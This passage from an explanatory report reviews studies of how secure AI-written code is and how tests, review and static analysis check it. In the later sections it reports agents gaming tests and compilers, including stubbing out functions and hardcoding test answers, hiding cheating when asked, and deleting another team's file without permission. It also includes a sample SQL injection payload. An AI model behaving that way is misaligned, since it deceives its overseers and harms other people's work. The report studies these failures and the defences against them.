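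Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied people working with an AI assistant, because people can reject its bad suggestions. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, they gave 47 participants, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an AI assistant and 14 could not.

One task needed almost the same protection as the importer, because the program had to refuse to open files outside a certain folder. Of the participants with an assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. The assistant often suggested checking how the path begins, which is inadequate. In a database task, 36% of the participants with an assistant left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without.

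On every task, participants with an assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without one rated theirs. Those who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less.

The evidence that assistants made code less secure overall was weaker. Across all tasks, after accounting for participants' experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

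### Last Secure Code Benchmark

Today's agents write whole features and test their own work, so results for an autocomplete tool from 2021 are weak evidence about them. In October 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues) tested six agents on 450 tasks. The tasks came from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 were already public, and security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code and asked agents to write a replacement from a description.

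Each vulnerability was the basis for three tasks. An agent had to fill in the affected functions, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a large part of the project. The task descriptions explained what the software should do but never mentioned security.

After an agent finished, the researchers ran two hidden sets of tests. The functional tests checked that the code did its job, and the security tests carried out a real attack on the running program. The researchers validated the tests on the original, flawed code, which had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and on a repaired version, which had to pass both. They also pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments, which don't affect how code runs, and rejected any security tests that passed the still-flawed code.

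| Agent | Working code | Working and secure | Secure in all three versions of the task | Working and secure, with a security reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
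| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 did best, producing working code in 410 of the 450 tasks. The attack succeeded in 297 of those 410 cases (72%). A team that merged whatever passed the functional tests would have released the vulnerability most of the time.

In one of the cases, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild another importer, a service that reads configuration files from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, used them to find and fix a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the uploaded files with a library setting that lets their author create arbitrary objects on the server, and all four attacks succeeded. None of Kimi-K3's checks had used hostile input. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the same library's safe setting.

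#### Larger tasks

The six agents produced working code in an average of 93% of the function tasks and 80% of the larger tasks, which involved rebuilding part of a project. The average share of code that was both working and secure rose only from 22% to 23%. Wu and colleagues say that security held steady or improved with larger tasks for every agent, but their own figures show it falling for three of the six. Without GPT-5.6-Sol, which rose from 20% to 31%, the average would have fallen slightly.

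They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and repeat the original mistake, while one that builds a module from scratch chooses its own design. That may be true of GPT-5.6-Sol, but there is little evidence of it for the other agents.

Judging by the original code, the function tasks required an average of 155 lines and the project tasks 4,120. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer looking for the same vulnerability would need about half an hour to read the smaller change and almost 14 hours to read the larger one.

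#### Rules that nobody wrote down

How often agents wrote secure code depended heavily on the type of flaw. These figures combine all six agents:

| Type of flaw | What safe code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Check that data fits in the space reserved for it | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | Keep files where they belong | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop user input from running as a command | 23.9% |
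| Access control | Check that this user is allowed to do this | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch things the user should not be able to reach | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave out data the user should not see | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain that good programmers and good agents check the length of a list as a normal part of writing a loop. But which data to hide or which addresses to block depends on rules about how people will use the software, and the descriptions didn't include those rules. The two lowest figures come from only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but all six agents did badly on them.

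A single missing check can make code unsafe. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, has a function that fetches a file from an address the user supplies, and that address can point to the server's own disk. All six agents wrote code that would read any file the user named, including the server's list of user accounts. The official fix checks that the file is inside the folder for AI models.

A reviewer could spot the flaw only by knowing which files users may read, as with the aircraft maintenance rule described earlier. The reviewer could ask a colleague, but the agents in the benchmark could not ask anyone.

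#### A reminder about security

Wu and colleagues also gave four of the agents the same tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code. Three of them improved by 15 to 22 percentage points, while the share of working code hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one point. The agents evidently could avoid many of these flaws but did not do so unprompted. Similarly, the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments found far more vulnerabilities when asked to look for them.

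The reminder had little effect on information exposure or server-side request forgery. An agent can't follow a company's rules if it has no information about them, however carefully it works.

### How existing flaws spread

Agents read the code around their task to learn how a project does things, and if that code is unsafe, they may copy its flaws. In an early study of Copilot, Pearce and colleagues found that when a file already contained a vulnerable database query, all but one of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable too.

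Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this on current agents. They chose 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where the code had once contained a memory-safety flaw, removed the code there, and asked agents to rewrite it. Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and had the same kind of flaw in the other.

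GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code in 91% of attempts when similar code was safe and in 42% when it was not. Across five agents, the gap between these two rates averaged 35 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49.

Instructions changed the size of the gap but didn't close it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened it to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code every time when the similar code was safe, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

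The effect was much smaller when agents did not need to look at the other code. In a second experiment, three agents wrote 96 new web applications in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Unsafe existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and safe existing applications raised it by 4.4.

The 35-point gap probably overstates what happens in a typical project. Sun and colleagues picked places with similar code nearby and edited that code so it consistently supported either the safe or the unsafe version, while a real project may contain a mixture. They also studied single tasks, and nobody has yet measured whether flaws multiply as agents work on a project for months.

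Still, the result gives reviewers reason for concern, because a vulnerability they miss can be copied into later code. Reviewers also tend to be reassured when new code follows the project's conventions, as a copied flaw does.

When asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, three agents identified the vulnerability in 70% of cases on average. They rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in its final message for 12% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers asked only about code they knew was flawed, so it is unclear how often the question would produce false alarms on sound code.

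### Whether newer models write safer code

The security company Veracode has tested many models on the same kinds of task two years in a row. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the models passed 56% of the company's security tests on average, compared with 55% in the first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, so it has an interest in concluding that models are not improving.

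An average over many models can also hide progress by the best ones. More than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%, but companies don't have to use those models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) found a similar spread among four Claude models given 26 requests prone to security problems. Static analysis found no problems in 54% of the first drafts by Opus 4.8, compared with only 31% of those by the smaller Haiku 4.5.

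The choice of tasks affects the average at least as much. In Veracode's tests, models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The same models would average 49% on a test split evenly between the two, and 66% if three quarters of the tasks were about SQL injection. The flat average is therefore decent evidence that some kinds of flaw remain common, but weak evidence of how safe a given company's code is.

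### Why benchmark rates do not apply to ordinary code

Wu and colleagues' finding that three quarters of agents' work was vulnerable applies to their benchmark, not to agents' work in general. Every task came from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and when choosing among public vulnerabilities, the researchers favoured those with larger repairs in larger projects. Most changes to a program, such as renaming a button or correcting a total, give an agent little opportunity to introduce a vulnerability.

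If 40 of every 1,000 changes involved a decision that security depends on, and agents got 75% of those decisions wrong, 30 changes, or 3%, would be vulnerable. The 40 is invented, but the example shows how a high failure rate on a benchmark could occur alongside a low rate of vulnerabilities in everyday work.

Other benchmarks give different rates, even for leading agents. Kadam reports that on SusVibes, which also uses tasks from real projects, agents wrote working but insecure code about 40% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the equivalent figure ranged from 56% to 75%.

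The benchmark also can't show whether agents are worse than people, because no people took part. The developers of the original code had, by definition, got every task wrong, but a new group of programmers given the same descriptions might do better or worse than the agents. Some agents also reproduced the original projects' code from memory, flaws included, which they could not do with a company's private code.

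The main results describe agents that had no instructions about security. A company can add such instructions to every request automatically, and the reminder experiment suggests that this would prevent many of the flaws. But the company may also tell its agents to follow the style of its existing code, which made security worse in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Some studies report high rates of vulnerabilities only because of their method. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write nine office scripts and found vulnerabilities in all of them. They had asked an AI reviewer to list up to five problems per script. It listed five for every script, 45 in total, and included code that the program never used, but a reviewer that always lists the maximum would report problems in any program.

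### Flaws in public code

Studies of real projects find much lower rates. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool and found a potential vulnerability in 12.1% of the 7,117 files they checked with static analysis. The rate for Python was 16% to 19%, about twice the rate for JavaScript.

The study used files collected in February 2024, over 90% of which credited ChatGPT, so it predates coding agents. It has no comparison with human-written files. It also counted everything below the comment crediting the AI tool as AI-written, although in half of the flawed files the first flaw was more than 43 lines below that comment, where a person may have written the code.

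*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents with people working on popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the lines added in each pull request for patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agent-written pull requests and 4.6% of human-written ones.

Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, but its changes were also far longer, with a median of 495 lines compared with 52 for people. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

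This is the best available comparison with people, and it shows no sign that agents were worse. However, people may have given the agents easier work. The search also could not detect missing checks. One of its patterns matches a file path built inside the command that opens the file, so it would probably miss the importer above, which builds the path two lines earlier. Most of the flaws that agents handled worst in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are of a kind that such a search can't detect.

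Two other studies suggest that typical changes are harmless. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at agent-written changes that projects had accepted or rejected without comment, and found that 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that bug fixes followed AI-written commits less often than expected by chance. But counts of bug fixes, like counts of bug reports, leave out flaws that nobody has noticed.

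Changes meant to improve security deserve more suspicion. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often contained weaknesses of their own, including injection and path traversal (the flaw in the importer). Projects merged many of these patches anyway, and rejected others more often for inactivity or missing tests than for a clear technical fault.

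### More code at the same flaw rate

Veracode's report points out that an unchanged failure rate now applies to much more code. Even a lower rate can leave a team with more vulnerabilities in total. If agents took over all of a team's work and the share of suspicious changes fell from 4.6% to 2.9%, as in Kraishan's data, a 59% increase in submitted changes would bring the number of suspicious ones back to its old level. With the 36% increase that Chen and Stratton measured, the team would still have fewer suspicious changes than before. With eight times as many changes, it would have five times as many suspicious ones.

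The number of flaws that reach users also depends on how many changes someone reads:

missed flaws = flaw rate × (changes submitted − share of flaws caught × changes read carefully)

Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week, 3% of them contain a security flaw, and reviewers catch half of the flaws in the changes they read carefully. If they read all 100 carefully, they catch 1.5 flaws a week and miss 1.5. Now suppose the team submits 136 changes with the same flaw rate, but reviewers can still read only 100 carefully and approve the rest without inspection. The changes now contain 4.08 flaws a week, and reviewers still catch 1.5, so they miss 2.58. The number of changes has grown by 36% and the number of missed flaws by 72%.

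To bring the number of missed flaws back to 1.5, the agents would have to lower their flaw rate from 3% to about 1.7%. Letting the extra 36 changes wait would also keep the number at 1.5, but the backlog would grow. It is hard to leave only the low-risk changes unread, because a request to import documents does not look like a security matter.

When a model repairs a security flaw, someone needs to review the repair as well. Surikov had models repair their own code, and 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of security warning.

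Safer agents would reduce the number of missed flaws, but reviewers would still have to read just as much code because they can't tell beforehand which changes are sound. A reviewer reads about 33 changes for every vulnerable one at a flaw rate of 3%, and 100 at a rate of 1%. Reviewers who read 99 harmless changes in a row may well grow less careful, as Anthropic suspects its employees did when approving agents' commands.

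## What tests can and cannot check

A reviewer who has read 99 harmless changes may skim the hundredth. But once someone has written a test for what the program should do in a particular case, a server runs it on every later change, which takes almost no human time.

One of the tests for the vacation function described earlier books 5 days for an employee who has 20 and checks that 15 remain. Suppose the test takes ten minutes to write, and it takes two minutes to check by hand that a change has not broken the calculation. If 20 changes a week could affect the calculation, the test saves 40 minutes of checking a week for as long as the company's vacation rules stay the same. But it covers only that one case, and someone still has to think of the others.

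### How often a fault escapes random tests

Suppose a change contains a fault that one input in 1,000 triggers, and a team tries it on inputs chosen at random. Each test has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. The chance that all of them miss it is:

chance of escape = (1 − p)^n

If a share p of inputs triggers a fault, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When one input in 1,000 triggers the fault, 300 tests all pass with probability 0.999^300, or about 74%. If people then use the feature 100,000 times a day, the fault shows up about 100 times a day.

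| Inputs that trigger the fault | Escapes 300 tests | Escapes 3,000 tests | Escapes 3 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 5% |

If each test has a probability p of triggering a bug, it takes about 3/p tests to reduce the chance of missing the bug to 5%. Computers can often run that many, but the formula assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones people will use, the tests are independent, and each test can detect a wrong result.

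A tester who chooses awkward inputs does better than the formula predicts. A single test that books −1 days would expose the fault in the vacation function. An agent's own tests can do much worse. If the agent overlooks negative numbers, neither its code nor its tests will cover them, and 3,000 tests will miss the fault just as two did. The formula also doesn't apply to attackers, who look for the one input in a million that works. This is one reason so much of the code in Wu and colleagues' benchmark passed its functional tests but was still open to attack.

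Recognising a wrong result can be the hardest part of testing. Random inputs work for the vacation function because no booking should ever raise the balance, so an increase reveals a bug. For a program that calculates income tax, a random income is useless as a test unless there is another way to find the correct tax.

### Strengthening the tests of a well-known benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. Each comes with tests from the original developers, and a problem counts as solved if an agent's patch passes them. Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026.

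*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of these solutions were right. One task concerned how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. Python requires the password to be text at that point, so the official fix converts it first. The original test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five agent-written patches passed without the conversion, but they would fail if someone's settings stored the password as a number.

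SWE-ABS looks for gaps like this in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the problem report, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

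In the second stage, a model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the official fix. If a wrong patch still passes the improved tests, the model writes a new test to catch it. If a correct alternative fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

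The second stage contributed much more than the tests for lines that had not run. The model's first batch of extra tests exposed at least one faulty patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for those lines raised this only to 198, while adding tests based on deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of lines the tests run. These results suggest that coverage is a weak measure, as does the example of the vacation function, whose two tests ran every line.

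#### Whether the stronger tests are too strict

A test based on the official fix may reject a patch that solves the problem differently. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found such tests in 53. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. If they had left those 53 tasks out instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Stronger tests may reject a patch for lacking behaviour that the problem report never required. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They judged 8 to be correct, mostly because the test checked a detail that the report had left open. An AI model then classified the other 52 by whether the report required the behaviour they lacked. It classified the behaviour as required for 6 patches, not required for 32 and unclear for 14.

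If the same proportions held across the benchmark, only about 2% of passing patches would clearly fall short of the request, or 7% including the unclear cases. This estimate is rough because the sample covers one project and no person checked the model's judgements. But it suggests that the 19.78% is the share of patches that behave differently from the official fix in some relevant case, which is not always a fault.

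People can reasonably disagree about whether the agent's code in the password example is correct. The problem report did not mention numeric passwords, so an agent that ignored them did what it was told. A user whose password is a number would still say that the software is broken. Experienced developers handle many such cases without being asked, but a test can check for a case only after someone has decided that the software should handle it.

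OpenAI explains that tests written alongside a particular change can be too strict for judging other solutions, because they were meant only to validate that change. A team that reuses such tests to judge its agents will therefore accept some faulty code and reject some correct code.

### Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

In a study published in March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who normally decide whether to accept a patch, to review 296 agent-written patches. The maintainers came from three projects in the benchmark and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

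The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other and with past decisions, so METR expressed each model's results as a share of that 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agent-written patches that passed the tests. Some did not fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests could not check.

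The human-written fixes averaged about 17 lines, which a person can read in a few minutes, so the maintainers did not reject patches for being too long to follow. The agents had only one attempt, though, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

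The study and SWE-ABS measured different things, so their figures of a half and a fifth do not conflict. Additional tests can catch wrong behaviour, but they cannot check whether the next person to work on the code will understand it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent whose goal is to make the tests pass has easier options than writing good software. It can delete a failing test, change the expected answer, or write code that recognises the test. This version of the vacation function passes both of the earlier tests:

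```python
def book_vacation(employee, days):
    if days == 5:
        employee.balance = 15
        return 15
    raise ValueError("Not enough vacation days left")
```

Anyone who reads these five lines will see the trick, but a reader could easily overlook them in a change of 5,000 lines.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and acting without permission. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

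Cheating rates varied widely by model, from less than 1% of runs for the best to more than 60% for the worst. The scenarios cover many kinds of work, so these rates do not show how often an agent would cheat on a company's own test suite.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all of them cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Agents' answers seem more reliable when the problem is an unintended mistake, since those that Sun and colleagues questioned usually identified the vulnerabilities in their own code.

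An agent can also pass a test from memory, without trying to cheat. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of 67 Django problem reports, with no access to the code. For 38 of them, it reproduced every changed line of the official fix that was not already in the report. According to Kadam, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of this kind of contamination. An agent is less likely to have memorized a company's private code, so a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do there.

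#### Who checks the tests

Agents now write many of the tests too. As described earlier, projects that merged some changes without human review left most of their agent-written test changes unread. Teams can check some of these tests automatically.

One way to check a new test is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. A test that passes both before and after a repair does not test the repair. This method would not catch the flaw in the earlier test of the export button, which passes even if the file is empty.

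Another technique is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether any test fails. Suppose the original vacation function refuses a request when `days > employee.balance`, and the tool changes `>` to `>=`. Employees can then no longer book all of their remaining days, yet both tests still pass. The team can see from this that it needs a test that books exactly 20 of 20 days. But mutation testing alters existing code, so it is poor at revealing a missing rule, such as the ban on negative numbers.

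A team can also have a different person or agent write the tests from the original request, without seeing the code. If the coding agent can't edit those tests, the code and the tests are less likely to share a misunderstanding. A reviewer can then start with the tests, which may be easier to judge than the code. For example, a reviewer who can't program can still see that an employee with 20 days of leave who books 5 should have 15 left.

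### How Bun's tests supported a million-line change

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is a strong example of tests replacing people reading the code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, and merged the result after 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. This is an insider's account, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

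The change added more than a million lines, which the agents wrote at up to 1,300 lines a minute. One person reading 300 lines an hour would have needed over 3,300 hours, or about 83 working weeks, to read them all.

#### What the tests covered

Bun's developers had built up a test suite over the years that, on Linux, ran 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.4 million individual comparisons. Some tests checked for memory leaks, while others started about 10,000 processes or used up all the network connections a machine allows. The developers had written the suite in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions.

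The agents also used the test results to decide what to fix. When the complete suite first ran on Bun's test servers, tests in 972 of about 4,170 files failed. Groups of agents worked through the failures, and two days later only 23 files still had failing tests. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. He also checked that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

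Sumner had reason to check, because some agents had earlier found a way around his instructions. He had told them to make all the code compile, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. They replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions so that AI reviewers would reject such workarounds, and the agents stopped using them within hours.

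#### What Sumner read

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and read over the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the port, he read the agents' output to look for problems, and when he found one, he usually corrected the process rather than the code.

Two AI reviewers examined every change. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the versions, and also read much of the code himself with the old and new versions side by side. He doesn't say how much he read, but it can only have been part of it, because someone reading 300 lines an hour for all 264 hours of those 11 days would have read about 79,000 lines.

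The comparison was also easier than an ordinary review. Sumner had asked for a close translation that kept the old structure, so a reader who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust code and look for differences. The reader did not have to judge whether the design was sensible, because Bun already used it.

#### What got past the tests

By July 2026, Bun's developers had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, an agent had written 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A test would have needed more than 270,000 file names to reveal the fault, but a reader might have noticed it immediately because a comment beside the number marked it as temporary.

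Another fault was much harder to see. Programmers often include checks that run during development. In Zig, the code inside this check always ran, but the Rust equivalent left it out of the version built for users. That code also updated a list the program needed, so a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working for some users. The development version still worked, and the two lines looked almost the same. A reviewer would have had to know how the two languages differ to catch the fault by reading.

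The tests also missed a bug that the agents copied from the original code, which miscounted by one at the end of a list. In the old version, the bug could have let the program write past the end of the list without warning. Rust checks for this, so the new version stopped with an error.

One test failed because the Rust version of Bun was better than the old one. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message, but the Rust version used less memory and was able to read the file. In such a case, a person has to decide whether the program or the test is out of date.

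Nineteen faults is a very good result for a program of this size, roughly one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the switch. But the fault count is early. Willison (2026) noted on 19 July that Bun's own users could still get the new version only as a trial release.

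The developers kept checking the code after the tests passed. Once it was merged, they ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that cause failures. The fuzzing ran the parts of Bun that read files and code 100 billion times and led to about 15 further changes, which people reviewed.

Bun's history also shows the limits of a large test suite. The old version had the same tests, a tool that checked every change for memory errors, and continuous fuzzing. Its developers still kept finding crashes and memory leaks, which is why Sumner wanted to leave Zig.

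### How GitHub rebuilt the software behind Copilot

GitHub made a similar translation more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub used Copilot to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, turning TypeScript into 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Meanwhile, the old and new parts worked together, and GitHub kept releasing new versions. Automated tests and human reviewers both checked the work.

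| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Approach | everything at once | one part at a time |
| Time to read it all at 300 lines an hour | over 3,300 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| Full-time readers needed to keep pace | about 50 | about 5 |

The last row assumes that each person reads for 40 hours a week. A large company could have five people read full time, though that is a heavy commitment, but nobody could have organised 50 qualified readers for Bun. GitHub's changes were still very long, averaging about 6,250 lines, or 21 hours of reading.

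The gradual approach also makes it easier to trace faults that get past the tests, because users meet them soon after the change that caused them and developers have only a few recent changes to search. Bun's developers had to search a million new lines for the cause of each fault, although they could compare the new code with the old.

### When tests can replace reading

Bun and GitHub each already had a program that did what they wanted. For almost any input, the old version could supply the right answer, or at least the answer users were used to. A team in this position can run the old and new versions on millions of inputs and have a person look only at the cases where the outputs differ.

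SWE-ABS depends on the same advantage. It added tests for about $5 per improved task, but only because it had the official fix to compare with. A problem that nobody has solved yet has no official fix, so the model writing the tests would have to guess the right behaviour.

Other software also has some kind of reference. Tests of a program that reads a standard file format can use the published standard and files from other programs. If a program compresses data, unpacking the result should return the original. Many routine changes, such as reorganising code or replacing an outdated component, should not change the program's behaviour, so the existing tests still apply. Rewrites have also become more common now that agents make them practical. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists others at Shopify, X and Discord.

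A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI described a product that three engineers began from scratch with its Codex agent. After five months it had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The code grew by about 2,300 lines a day per engineer, which would take nearly eight hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Tests could confirm that new changes did not break earlier features, but someone had to decide what each new feature should do before it could be tested.

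The amount of reviewing time that tests can save therefore depends on the kind of work a team does. Suppose a team receives 136 changes a week and can read 100 carefully. If the other 36 only reorganise or translate code that good tests already cover, the team can check those lightly and keep up. If agents raise the total to 800, the team can keep up only if at least 700 are of that kind. Few teams have such a high share of these changes, because customers mostly pay for software to do new things.

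## What static analysis and machine-checked proofs can guarantee

A test checks a program on particular inputs, and someone has to know the right result for each. Static analysis tools examine the code without running it, so they can find problems that would occur on inputs nobody has tried. The simplest tools run in seconds but guarantee little. Formal verification can rule out a fault for every possible input, but only after someone has stated exactly what counts as a fault.

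### Type checkers and pattern rules

A type checker confirms that every operation in a program receives a kind of value it can use, such as a whole number, text or a date. If a programmer declares that the vacation function takes a whole number of days, the checker rejects any code that passes it the word "five". It accepts −5, because that is also a whole number. Stricter checkers rule out more errors. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most code that could misuse memory, which is largely why Sumner moved Bun to Rust.

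Other tools search the code for patterns that are often unsafe. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree that shows its structure and searches the tree, while Semgrep uses rules that look much like the code they match. A rule can flag every use of MD5, an outdated way of protecting passwords, even when reviewers don't know it is unsafe. Most uninstructed reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment missed it.

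A rule that matches code patterns flags a pattern even when the task requires it. For example, one Semgrep rule warns about web servers that accept connections from any network address. Some of the tasks that Lunghi and colleagues gave to AI models required this setting, because the tests could not reach the program without it. Models that received the warning removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first.

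### Tracing data through a program

A tool can detect some vulnerabilities only by following data from one line to another. It needs lists of the places where untrusted data enters a program, the operations where that data could do harm, and the steps that make it safe. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that GitHub's CodeQL first converts the program into a database that records how data flows through it, then searches the database for dangerous routes.

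Suppose an agent writes this function for looking up customers:

```python
def find_customer(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return database.execute(query)
```

Anyone who visits the page controls `request.args`, so the tool marks `name` as untrusted. The next line puts `name` into `query`, so the tool marks `query` as well. The last line runs `query` as a database command, and no earlier step has made it safe. The tool therefore reports a possible SQL injection and shows the path the untrusted data took. The report is correct. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the query's condition true for every customer and gets the entire customer list.

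The usual repair sends the name to the database separately from the command:

```python
    return database.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats whatever the visitor types as a name, and the warning disappears.

If untrusted data arrives through a function that is not on the tool's list, the tool misses the flaw. Lunghi and colleagues cite research in which established tools missed flaws and raised false alarms because their fixed lists did not suit the application. To save time, most tools follow data through only a limited number of functions. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) identifies this limit as a major cause of false alarms. For example, if the function that cleans the data is beyond the limit, the tool may report a flaw that isn't there.

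Data tracing does not help with this function:

```python
def download_invoice(request, user):
    number = int(request.args["number"])
    return invoices[number].pdf
```

The second line accepts only a whole number, so nobody can insert a command. But a customer who changes the number in the web address can read someone else's invoice. The same code would be fine for public brochures, and no general rule can distinguish the two cases. A tool can find the flaw only after someone specifies who may do what, for instance that every function returning an invoice must first check that the invoice belongs to the user. Once a team has written that rule, the tool can apply it to every later change, including those that nobody reads.

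### How many flaws the tools miss

For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers checked AI-written code samples by hand, looking for one type of flaw in each, and compared their verdicts with those of two tools. They found that 39% of the samples were vulnerable. The reported error rates work out to roughly these numbers per 100 samples:

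| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples flagged | 13 | 21 |
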